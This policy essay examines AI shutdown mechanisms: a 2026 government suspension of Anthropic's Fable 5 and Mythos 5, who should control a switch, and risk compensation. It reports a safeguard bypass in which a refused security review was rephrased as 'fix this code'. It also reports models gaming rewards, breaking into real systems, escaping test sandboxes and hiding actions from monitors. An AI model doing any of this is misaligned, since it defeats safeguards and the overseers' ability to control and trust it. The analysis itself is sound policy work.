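The clearest case of a government using a switch on a frontier model is the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026. They share the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers.

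That week, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, were stress-testing Fable 5, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. On the night of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

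Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Digital Today, relaying a Politico report, also says officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Both sides agree that Anthropic did not withdraw the models when asked.

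At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to export either model to any country or any "foreign person" anywhere. This included foreigners in the United States, even Anthropic's own employees. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that American customers lost the models too because it could not check nationality in real time. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out in *The Off Switch* that the company does not collect this information, which protects users' privacy but left it unable to comply more narrowly.

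The government seems to have wanted this result. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the order meant the model could not remain available. Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the unnamed people who described the call are right, the government used its power over exports to shut down the model domestically.

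### A written order and spoken evidence

Anthropic received the directive in writing, although Chamberlain Hrdlicka says it received only verbal notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, refers to a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Lutnick signed it and describes it as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

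The mistake may come from Anthropic's complaint that the government had given only verbal evidence of the bypass. Anthropic did have a written order, but it did not explain the security concern, which made the decision hard to contest.

### What the evidence showed

Anthropic later reviewed Amazon's report and showed it to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. By her account, which Mowshowitz quotes, Amazon's researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws planted in it. Fable 5 refused when they asked for a security review, but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". They turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, using several manual steps.

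Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. But every other model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Moussouris concluded that defenders need AI to do this work and that this work should never have triggered an export control.

The government considered the bypass more serious. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks described the order as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also accused the company of failing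 to "honor" a recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

One can defend the government without thinking that the demonstration itself was dangerous, because a technique that gets past a model's safeguards once might later be used to get something more harmful. Mowshowitz suggests testing this on a real, unrepaired program in which Mythos 5 can find an exploit that weaker models cannot, to see whether Amazon's technique gets the exploit out of Fable 5. The result would have been much better evidence than a repair that other models could make.

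Anthropic has the stronger technical case on the published evidence, although it has an obvious interest and chose the outside expert. Officials may still have been right to act on the first day, when they could not be sure how serious the bypass was. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks the evidence was worthless, argues that the White House needs the power to take such a model offline and that Anthropic should have complied while it argued. It is harder to defend keeping Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks after specialists had time to examine the report.

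Anthropic objected that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a frontier model, because no known safeguard blocks every bypass. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed such a power in an essay, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

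### Whether the order was lawful

Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the order's legal basis plausible but uncertain. Export law covers technology as well as goods, and it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A model's weights best fit the definition of technology, but customers never receive them, so a rule limited to weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. The model's answers might also count as technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack.

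It is much less clear that merely using a model over the internet is an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter relies partly on regulation 744.22, which raises a further doubt. Mowshowitz notes that this rule concerns items meant for use in listed countries such as China and Russia, whereas the letter applied to the whole world.

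The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

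No court ruled on any of this during the suspension. The 2018 export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic might win if a judge heard the case, but that suing could end its chance of a settlement and look like a declaration of war on the White House. Any right of appeal is weaker when the company will still need the goodwill of the official it is challenging.

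### The return

The staged return began on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list or to their foreign staff. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

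Anthropic's new classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which made the product slightly less useful. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models, and computing power for the government's tests. These commitments may be sensible, but Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse them while its best product was off the market.

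It is unclear whether the government abused its power. Suspicion was natural, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which suggests that officials' worry about hacking extended beyond Anthropic. OpenAI complied under protest, so the government did not need to issue an order.

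The process made it very hard to tell a justified shutdown from a vindictive one. It also affected more than Anthropic. One person told Axios that the order amounted to licensing in practice and that companies would no longer dare to defy the White House. An official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, even though an executive order signed ten days earlier had disclaimed mandatory licensing. For a few days in late June, the only outside organisations that could use one of the world's most capable models were those on a government list. Davidson and his co-authors worry about this kind of exclusive access, although nobody was plotting a coup in this case.

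### Dependence on a switch in Washington

Foreign governments learned that an American official could cut them off without warning. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country relying on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked Washington to exempt British people and companies, but it refused. An American official told the New York Post that exempting even a close ally would be "completely illogical".

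Some allies had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, and the measure, which was meant to prevent cyberattacks, interrupted that work. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argued that the United States had shown that access to AI was a tool of foreign policy. She wrote that allies will remember this, while Chinese models remain outside American export controls.

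Customers drew similar conclusions. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers and installing open-weight models. He had organised an open letter against the order, so he was hardly neutral, and a backup contract doesn't mean that a customer has left. But customers may reject a safeguard that makes them dependent on someone else, as farmers did when they objected to sterile seeds. The switch won't affect those who move to open-weight models.

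### The Pentagon's own fear of being cut off

The US government dislikes this kind of dependence when it is the customer. Part of its dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026 was about whether a vendor could disable a model the military relied on. The dispute is sometimes described in those terms, but it began with, and was mainly about, what the military could do with a working model. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), Anthropic would not sign a contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use its models for autonomous killing or mass surveillance of Americans.

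The Pentagon justified its position partly by citing its fear of an interruption. Under Secretary Emil Michael complained in March of depending on a provider that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". Patel, who thinks the government was wrong to punish Anthropic, finds this worry reasonable. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to withdraw his Starlink satellite service from a war that Congress had not authorised. No military could safely rely on a service that a private company might withdraw during a war, even if the condition for withdrawing it sounds attractive.

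A presidential memorandum issued on 5 June addressed this worry by telling national-security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A week later, the administration interfered with AI systems its allies relied on, which is what the memorandum was meant to stop companies from doing to the United States.

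The memorandum also removes a check. If a military AI system began to malfunction, its developer would know it best but could not stop it without permission. If the system worked perfectly and a president used it unlawfully, only the president's subordinates could shut it down. The military has good reason to reject a private veto over its operations, but some other institution would then need a way to stop the system.

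### Switches built into chips

A shutdown switch built into the chip would reach systems whose developers refused to cooperate, wherever they ran. In May 2025, a US Senate bill proposed requiring advanced chips to at least be able to verify their location. That July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over suspicions that its H20 chip had a hidden means of remote control, which Nvidia denied.

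David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, set out the company's case in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025). He argued that hackers and hostile governments would look for any switch built into a chip, and that one flaw could expose hospitals, banks and everyone else using the hardware. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government project of the 1990s that would have given officials a way to read encrypted phone calls. A researcher found a serious weakness in it in 1994, and the project soon failed. Reber accepted functions such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner controls them, but he compared a switch that works without the owner's consent to a car dealer keeping a remote control for your parking brake.

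Nvidia's security argument doesn't depend on its motives, though the company did want to keep selling chips in China, where rumours of a switch could ruin its business. Engineers could make a switch harder to steal by requiring several keys, or limit it to a few large data centres, but they would still have to protect the keys for the life of every chip.

A more reliable chip switch would also concentrate more power. A failsafe chip would need new permission to keep running, so it would stop even if officials lost contact with it. But whoever issued the permissions could halt much of the world's AI by not renewing them. Governments that worry about one American letter are unlikely to accept this if Washington issues the permissions.

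### Who might hold the switch

Klaassen and Frazier ask who should trigger a shutdown, what it should turn off and when it would be justified. The June order was poor on all three points. One department made the formal decision without a published standard, and the order turned off Mythos 5 although the evidence concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. Giving the switch to a better holder would help with the first question, but every candidate can order a shutdown that isn't justified or fail to order one that is.

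| Holder | How it may stop too little | How it may stop too much |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It loses revenue by stopping and may play down the danger | It can cut off customers to win a commercial or political dispute |
| Minister or agency | It may lack expertise, or protect a favoured company | It can punish a disfavoured one, or overreact to a frightening report |
| Court | It waits for someone to sue and needs time to hear evidence | A judge may issue a broad order without understanding what depends on the system |
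| Several parties jointly | One may be absent, captured or unwilling to agree | They may all trust the same mistaken report |
| International body | Powerful members may block or ignore it | A dominant member could use it against rivals, and voters could not remove its leaders |

The developer can usually act fastest and knows the system best, so it should keep its switch unless there is a very good reason to take it away. A minister can consider people whom the developer has no financial reason to protect. Voters can also hold a minister responsible, but only if they find out what happened, and export letters are normally private.

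Courts are better suited to reviewing a shutdown than to ordering one in an emergency. Perez finds that existing institutions are worst at handling small harms that need stopping before they add up, and catastrophes that unfold too quickly for anyone to build a legal record. But courts can correct an official who goes too far. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Within four weeks, a judge blocked the suspension as too broad, and the department replaced it with a revised one in July.

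The companies that brought that case supplied boats and other services to the drilling industry. They had lost business, but they depended less on the regulator's goodwill than the oil producers did. This suggests that customers should also be able to challenge an AI shutdown, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not allow. For example, a hospital that lost access to an AI model might sue when the developer was afraid to.

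An international body in control of the switch could reassure countries that do not trust the United States or China, but it would probably act slowly. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards agreement in September 2005, and the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. Such a body might do better at inspecting data centres and agreeing on standards in advance, leaving emergency shutdowns to national authorities.

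### How many people should have to agree

Requiring several parties to agree protects against abuse but can delay or prevent a necessary stop. Suppose three parties share control of the switch, and each has a 20 per cent chance of failing to vote to stop a dangerous system and a 5 per cent chance of voting to stop a safe one after a false alarm. If they judge independently, the chance of each error depends heavily on how many must agree.

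| Rule | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of stopping a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| One holder decides alone | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three can stop it | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 48.8% | about 0.01% |

With these invented numbers, a two-out-of-three rule leads to fewer wrongful stops than a single holder and misses fewer real dangers. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates wrongful stops but misses nearly half the real dangers. The advantage of two out of three shrinks if the holders make the same mistakes. For example, three officials who had heard only that Amazon had broken through Fable 5's safeguards would probably have reached the same conclusion.

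Waiting for a second vote also takes time, so a law could let one holder order a short stop and require others to approve a longer one. American judges already use a version of this rule. They can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason. Under a 14-day limit, the June order would have lapsed on 26 June unless the government had justified an extension. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, 14 days seems long, and a limit of two or three days would force officials to produce evidence sooner.

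Perez proposes another way to spread the power to stop an agentic system. Everyone who controls part of the system, such as its developer or the business deploying it, would have a duty to maintain a means of stopping that part. Public authorities would have emergency power over the underlying infrastructure, such as data centres, in case the others failed. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence, so that the decision to stop a system did not depend on what the developer chose to report.

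This plan would make missed dangers less likely, because one party could act when another would not. It could also produce more wrongful stops, as the second row of the table suggests. An emergency power over data centres would also be more dangerous in the wrong hands than a power over one model. Perez accepts that lawmakers have to weigh stopping too much against stopping too little. The right to evidence he proposes for evaluators is probably the most valuable part of the plan, because it would help prevent both errors. In June, evaluators with this right could have read Amazon's report and tested the technique on other models before officials decided whether to keep Fable 5 offline.

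These arrangements would do little to stop an owner from using an obedient system to seize power, unless some of those who share control of the switch were independent of that owner. A president who appoints the minister, controls the agency and ignores the courts effectively has sole control of the switch. Dividing control among several institutions therefore protects people only while those institutions can refuse an order.

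## Whether a shutdown mechanism encourages greater risk-taking

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network praised the AI Kill Switch Act by saying that brakes let cars go fast. Drivers with good brakes can safely go faster, but some will take more risk than their brakes can handle, which is an example of risk compensation.

The argument for a shutdown mechanism depends on some extra risk-taking, because supporters want developers to build systems that would be too dangerous without one. This becomes a problem if developers and regulators take so much extra risk that it cancels out the mechanism's safety benefit.

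### How the benefit of a switch could disappear

In the earlier invented example, a switch that works nine times in ten cuts the average loss from a dangerous failure from 1,000 to 118, and building the system is then worth 4.1. If the developer becomes less careful and the chance of failure rises from 5 to about 8.5 per cent, that value falls to zero.

Whether the switch still does any good depends on what would have happened without it. If nobody would have built the system, people are taking a gamble because of the switch, and that gamble is worth nothing on average. But if the developer would have built it anyway, the switch has cut the expected loss from 50 to 10, and people would be worse off with the switch only if the chance of failure exceeded 42 per cent. Risk compensation is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that a switch makes building acceptable than to a law requiring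 switches on systems that companies would build anyway.

A shutdown switch makes people less careful because it reduces the expected harm from each added risk. The table shows how this affects whether to take a shortcut that adds one percentage point to the chance of dangerous failure, and whether to require a safety test that would halve the original 5 per cent chance.

| Chance the stop works | Expected loss from the shortcut | Expected loss the test would prevent |
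|---|---|---|
| No stop | 10 | 25 |
| 73 per cent | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 90 per cent | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Suppose the shortcut is worth 2 and the test costs 4. Without a shutdown switch, a developer that cared about everyone affected would reject the shortcut, and a regulator would require the test. If they believe the switch works 90 per cent of the time, the developer could reasonably take the shortcut and the regulator could reasonably waive the test. But both would be making a mistake if the switch actually works only 73 per cent of the time. A developer that bears only a tenth of the losses has even less reason to be careful, because with a 90 per cent switch its share of the expected loss from the shortcut is only about 0.12.

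People might also use the extra safety to build something more powerful. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. They argue that AI safety measures could likewise make failure worse, because a system that doesn't fail early will be more powerful when it does fail. In the invented example, the gain from building would disappear if the loss from an unstopped failure rose from 1,000 to 1,820, even if failure became no more likely.

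One reply is that a shutdown mechanism limits the damage when an AI system fails. That is reasonable if the mechanism works on systems of any capability, but it may well be less reliable on more capable ones. Cappelen and colleagues also point out that safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, including "physical devices to shut down power". However, they assume that a serious failure will happen eventually. If there is a good chance of developing advanced AI without one, a shutdown mechanism may be worth having even if it encourages some risk-taking.

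### Seat belts, helmets and masks

Much of the debate about risk compensation goes back to a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. He examined American car safety standards from the late 1960s, which covered features such as seat belts, and concluded that the standards had not reduced deaths overall because drivers in safer cars drove more aggressively. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about HIV-prevention drugs, says later research proved his results wrong.

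Studies of other devices have found smaller effects. In *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) used location data from Americans' phones and found that people under mask orders spent an average of 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home and went to restaurants more. They could not tell whether the orders increased or decreased transmission overall. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* describes risk compensation for masks as "at best partial", so masks would still have some benefit.

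The evidence on bicycle helmets is mixed. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, attached an eye tracker to either a helmet or a baseball cap. People wearing the helmet took more risks in a laboratory task where it offered no protection. But *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed, and another in which men rode faster with helmets but women did not. It also cites a meta-analysis that found helmets protected cyclists from injury, with limited evidence of negative effects.

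Hedlund's 2000 review concluded that risk compensation happens in some settings and not in others. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), he found that it depends on whether people notice the safeguard, how much they think it helps, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. All four conditions could easily hold for an AI developer, which would know about its own shutdown mechanism, might overrate it, could profit from moving faster, and largely sets its own pace.

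Risk compensation therefore seems quite likely in AI companies, but research on it has dealt almost entirely with personal injury and health. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the point about seat belts to AI, and argues that people should judge an AI model's safety as part of the larger system they use it in. A developer with an excellent shutdown mechanism would do badly by that standard if it released models recklessly.

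### When developers race

Competition gives developers a motive to spend extra safety on speed. In the model in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), each developer can work carefully or cut corners. Cutting corners is faster but may end in a disaster or setback. If it makes a developer v times as fast and the chance of a setback is q, careful development becomes the norm only when

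q > 1 − 1/(3v).

For a developer that can go 1.5 times as fast (v = 1.5), this threshold is about 0.78. A lower threshold, 1 − 1/v, is about 0.33. Between the two, developers would do better if they were all careful, but competition pushes them all to skip precautions. Below 0.33, they do better as a group by going fast.

In this model, a mediocre shutdown mechanism can leave developers worse off than having none, while a very good one helps them. If the mechanism cuts the chance of a setback from 0.85 to 0.6, developers who had been careful start cutting corners, and they all end up worse off. If it cuts the chance to 0.2, they still cut corners but end up better off. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) warns that punishing fast development when the risk is this low would reduce social welfare. But the model compares only the developers'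 own payoffs, so a race that benefits them could still be bad for everyone else.

People may be less sensitive to risk than the model assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played a racing game in which they could choose a faster but unsafe option. They chose it often in every version of the game, even when the risk to themselves could reach 90 per cent. If competition already makes people this reckless, a shutdown mechanism may not make them much more reckless. The participants were mainly South African or Polish and played a simplified game, so the result is only weak evidence about AI companies.

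### A false baseline of safety

Adam Thierer, the critic of the Kill Switch Act at the R Street Institute, told Reason that regulation could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting only the legal minimum "as opposed to competing on safety". This is plausible, but Thierer gives no example of a safety standard that had this effect. He discusses commercial drones, but his complaint is that American rules demanded too much.

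There is better evidence that a safeguard can make people too comfortable with a technology. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of such algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software. Others emphasize that officials can override the software, or require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

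Green found that people are bad at all of these kinds of oversight. Even after training, they often fail to act when the software gives no warning, and follow its advice when it is wrong. London police officers using live facial recognition, for instance, judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from defendants' risk scores, but in several places they have done so mainly to detain people whom the software recommended releasing.

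The promise of human oversight has helped governments justify using algorithms. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges could decide how much weight to give them. Green argues that oversight rules create "a false sense of security" and shift responsibility from the leaders who choose an algorithm to the staff who use it. A kill switch could similarly shift responsibility. After a disaster, people might blame the engineer who failed to press it and pay less attention to the executives who released the system.

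Green's study is about people checking individual decisions, whereas a shutdown operator makes far fewer decisions, some of them much easier. But the operator still has to take warnings seriously. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed training environments in use longer than they should have been.

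The best reply to Thierer and Green is that a minimum standard need not displace other standards. Laws requiring brakes did not prevent governments from requiring seat belts. Perez, for example, would combine the duty he proposes to maintain shutdown mechanisms with preparations for when a shutdown fails. Green would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it. If developers similarly had to publish the results of shutdown drills, regulators would be less likely to mistake a switch that is 73 per cent effective for one that is 90 per cent effective.

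Thierer's objection also depends on companies already having a standard above the legal minimum that they could abandon. Most have none for shutdown, at least on paper, because no frontier developer's safety framework in Perez's survey provides for halting a running model. A legal minimum could therefore hardly weaken their commitments on shutdown, though it might still take attention away from other safeguards.

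### What developers promised and what they did

Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This looks more like a response to competition than risk compensation, because the current policy ties delays to competitors' actions rather than to a new safeguard.

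Yet Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work that year. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The table is based on Anthropic's account, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

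| When (2026) | What the company did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview | The model was gaming its rewards |
| April, for about a month | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | Flawed environments were arriving faster than staff could fix them |
| Summer, for two weeks | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking |
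| Summer, for several weeks | Anthropic paused some hacking tests and higher-risk training | Claude models had broken into real systems during tests |
| September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |

These pauses show that companies will sometimes stop work without being ordered to, even when doing so is expensive. OpenAI said that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

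But the summer and autumn pauses mostly followed incidents. Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI disclosed one. OpenAI did slow work on Astra because of test results, before anyone reported harm from that model, but it was already dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident.

Anthropic's decision in February is better evidence that a company will act early. Staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned, and adding needless caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. They changed the training environments and went back to a version that had not yet learned these habits. Perez notes that Anthropic did not disclose this or the April freeze until August. Companies may therefore stop work more often than the public knows, though they have less reason to hide responsible decisions than reckless ones.

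None of these pauses took a released product away from customers. When OpenAI announced its summer pause, Fortune reported that work on customer-facing products was continuing. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would shut down a model that customers pay for and depend on.

The companies also decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after deciding that the run met new safety and security requirements, but had to pause again about three weeks later. During the second pause, it asked teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed those flaws before resuming. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of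 actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's summer pause a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she says developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios adds that there is no guarantee they will and mentions market pressure.

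Automatic stops would be less exposed to that pressure. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's new monitoring could also trigger an automatic pause, but the 30-minute rule OpenAI described in August relies on staff to pause the activity.

There is some evidence that faster development can outpace improved safeguards. Anthropic had expanded its checks on training environments with each generation of models, but by the spring it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. During the April freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use. Anthropic might have moved this fast without the better checks, so this doesn't show that they caused the faster pace.

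OpenAI's restart on 1 October fits the shutdown argument more closely. According to The Tribune, OpenAI resumed training after improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, among other measures, so better shutdown systems were part of its case for going ahead. Restarting may have been a sensible use of a better safeguard, but it would be the harmful kind of risk compensation if OpenAI overestimated how well those systems worked.

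## Whether the ability to stop makes it right to proceed

Suppose a shutdown mechanism reaches every copy of an AI system, the system cannot defeat it, and whoever controls it uses it promptly and honestly. In the earlier invented example, the gains from building the system would then clearly outweigh the losses, and many people would conclude that building it was right. But weighing gains against losses is only one standard for judging a risk, and a shutdown mechanism does much less to meet the others.

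### Expected benefit

On the simplest standard, a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total expected harm. A switch can make a system meet this standard, as it did in the example, but a system that was unlikely enough to fail would meet it without one. A switch is also not always enough, because even a perfect one doesn't prevent the damage done before the stop. If that damage rose from 20 to more than 200 in the example, the system would not be worth building.

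In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains when expected values are a good guide. If a region would have about 400 road deaths a year without compulsory seat belts and 300 with them, the rule will almost certainly save lives, because chance evens out over many accidents. It can't even out over a single nuclear war. If a working shutdown mechanism turns one possible catastrophe into a series of limited accidents, it therefore makes expected values more trustworthy, a benefit that the expected-value calculation itself doesn't show.

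Hansson's deeper objection is that the sum leaves out who gets hurt. He imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The one available repairman can fix it, but would have a 90 per cent chance of dying in the attempt. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Releasing it would kill ten people on average, so under the standard the repairman should be sent. Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him.

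Hansson's *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000) points out an odd contrast between economics and conventional risk analysis. Economists usually don't count taking money from the rich to give to the poor as an improvement if the rich object. Yet risk analysis lets the rich endanger a poor person against her will if they gain enough from it.

### Consent

One remedy is to ask the people at risk for their consent. But Hansson notes that if everyone had to agree, each of us could forbid strangers to drive in our town or heat their houses with coal, and society would come to a halt.

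Some philosophers ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. This does little to settle whether a shutdown mechanism makes AI development acceptable, because people differ in how cautious they are. One person might reject any AI system that could cause a catastrophe, however good its shutdown mechanism, while another might accept the same system without one.

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Ibo van de Poel, 2015) treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. Van de Poel doubts that individuals can give informed consent to such an experiment, partly because the information they would need may not exist yet. He proposes instead that a democratically legitimate body approve it, and that the people exposed to it be able to influence it and withdraw from it.

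Medical ethics shows why a shutdown switch cannot replace consent. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes three separate protections in the Nuremberg Code, which responded to Nazi experiments on human beings. Subjects must consent, they must be free to end the experiment, and the researchers must stop early if there is a risk of injury or death. A developer's switch resembles only the third protection. A doctor's promise to stop a trial if it goes badly does not mean that the patients agreed to take part.

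A shutdown switch is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for consent. People can knowingly accept a danger that nobody can stop, as they do when they make a parachute jump. They might also reasonably refuse to accept an AI system without a switch, but even if it has one, someone still has to ask whether they accept the system.

### A fair share of the risks and benefits

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, and asks when other considerations can override it. If none could, nobody would be allowed to drive, because driving puts other people at risk.

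Even if a good shutdown mechanism lowers the risk from advanced AI, there would need to be a cut-off below which imposing a risk no longer violates people's rights. The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could supply one. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, the theory has no obvious basis for ignoring a small chance of serious harm.

Hansson instead tries a series of rules, each of which corrects a fault in the one before.

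| A person may be put at risk only if... | The trouble with this rule |
|---|---|
| 1. A greater benefit to anyone outweighs the risk | Some people can profit by endangering others |
| 2. A greater benefit to that person outweighs the risk | It would forbid most driving, because a stranger's journey does nothing for her |
| 3. Rule 2 is met, or she and others face the same risk in a system that benefits her | She cannot accept one kind of risk in return for the benefits of another |
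| 4. The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | One class could gain a great deal while another did dangerous work for almost nothing |
| 5. That system is also equitable | Hansson leaves "equitable" to be specified |

He offers the fifth rule as a preliminary answer. A switch alone cannot satisfy the rule, because it reduces the risk without sharing the benefits. Nor is a switch necessary, since a fairly harmless system could satisfy the rule without one. But the owner of a dangerous system would find it very hard to justify leaving out a cheap switch, because other people would bear an avoidable risk to save the owner money.

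The weak point of Hansson's rule is the word "system", which could be defined so broadly that almost any risk might pass. A developer could say that the people it endangers will one day benefit from medicines that AI discovers, or that they already benefit from living in an economy that takes risks. Still, the rule rightly requires the developer to justify exposing each particular person to the risk by showing that the benefits reach her.

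### Harm that nobody can undo

The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against a serious threat, especially if waiting could have irreversible consequences. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the principle obliges states under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They concede that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is.

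A switch matters most under this standard. If a system's damage could keep growing until nobody could reverse it, nobody should build the system unless someone can stop it. But a switch isn't sufficient, because stopping the system doesn't undo harm, and the option value discussed earlier doesn't help people the system has already killed. Van de Poel accordingly treats being able and willing to stop as one condition, and reversing or compensating for harm as another.

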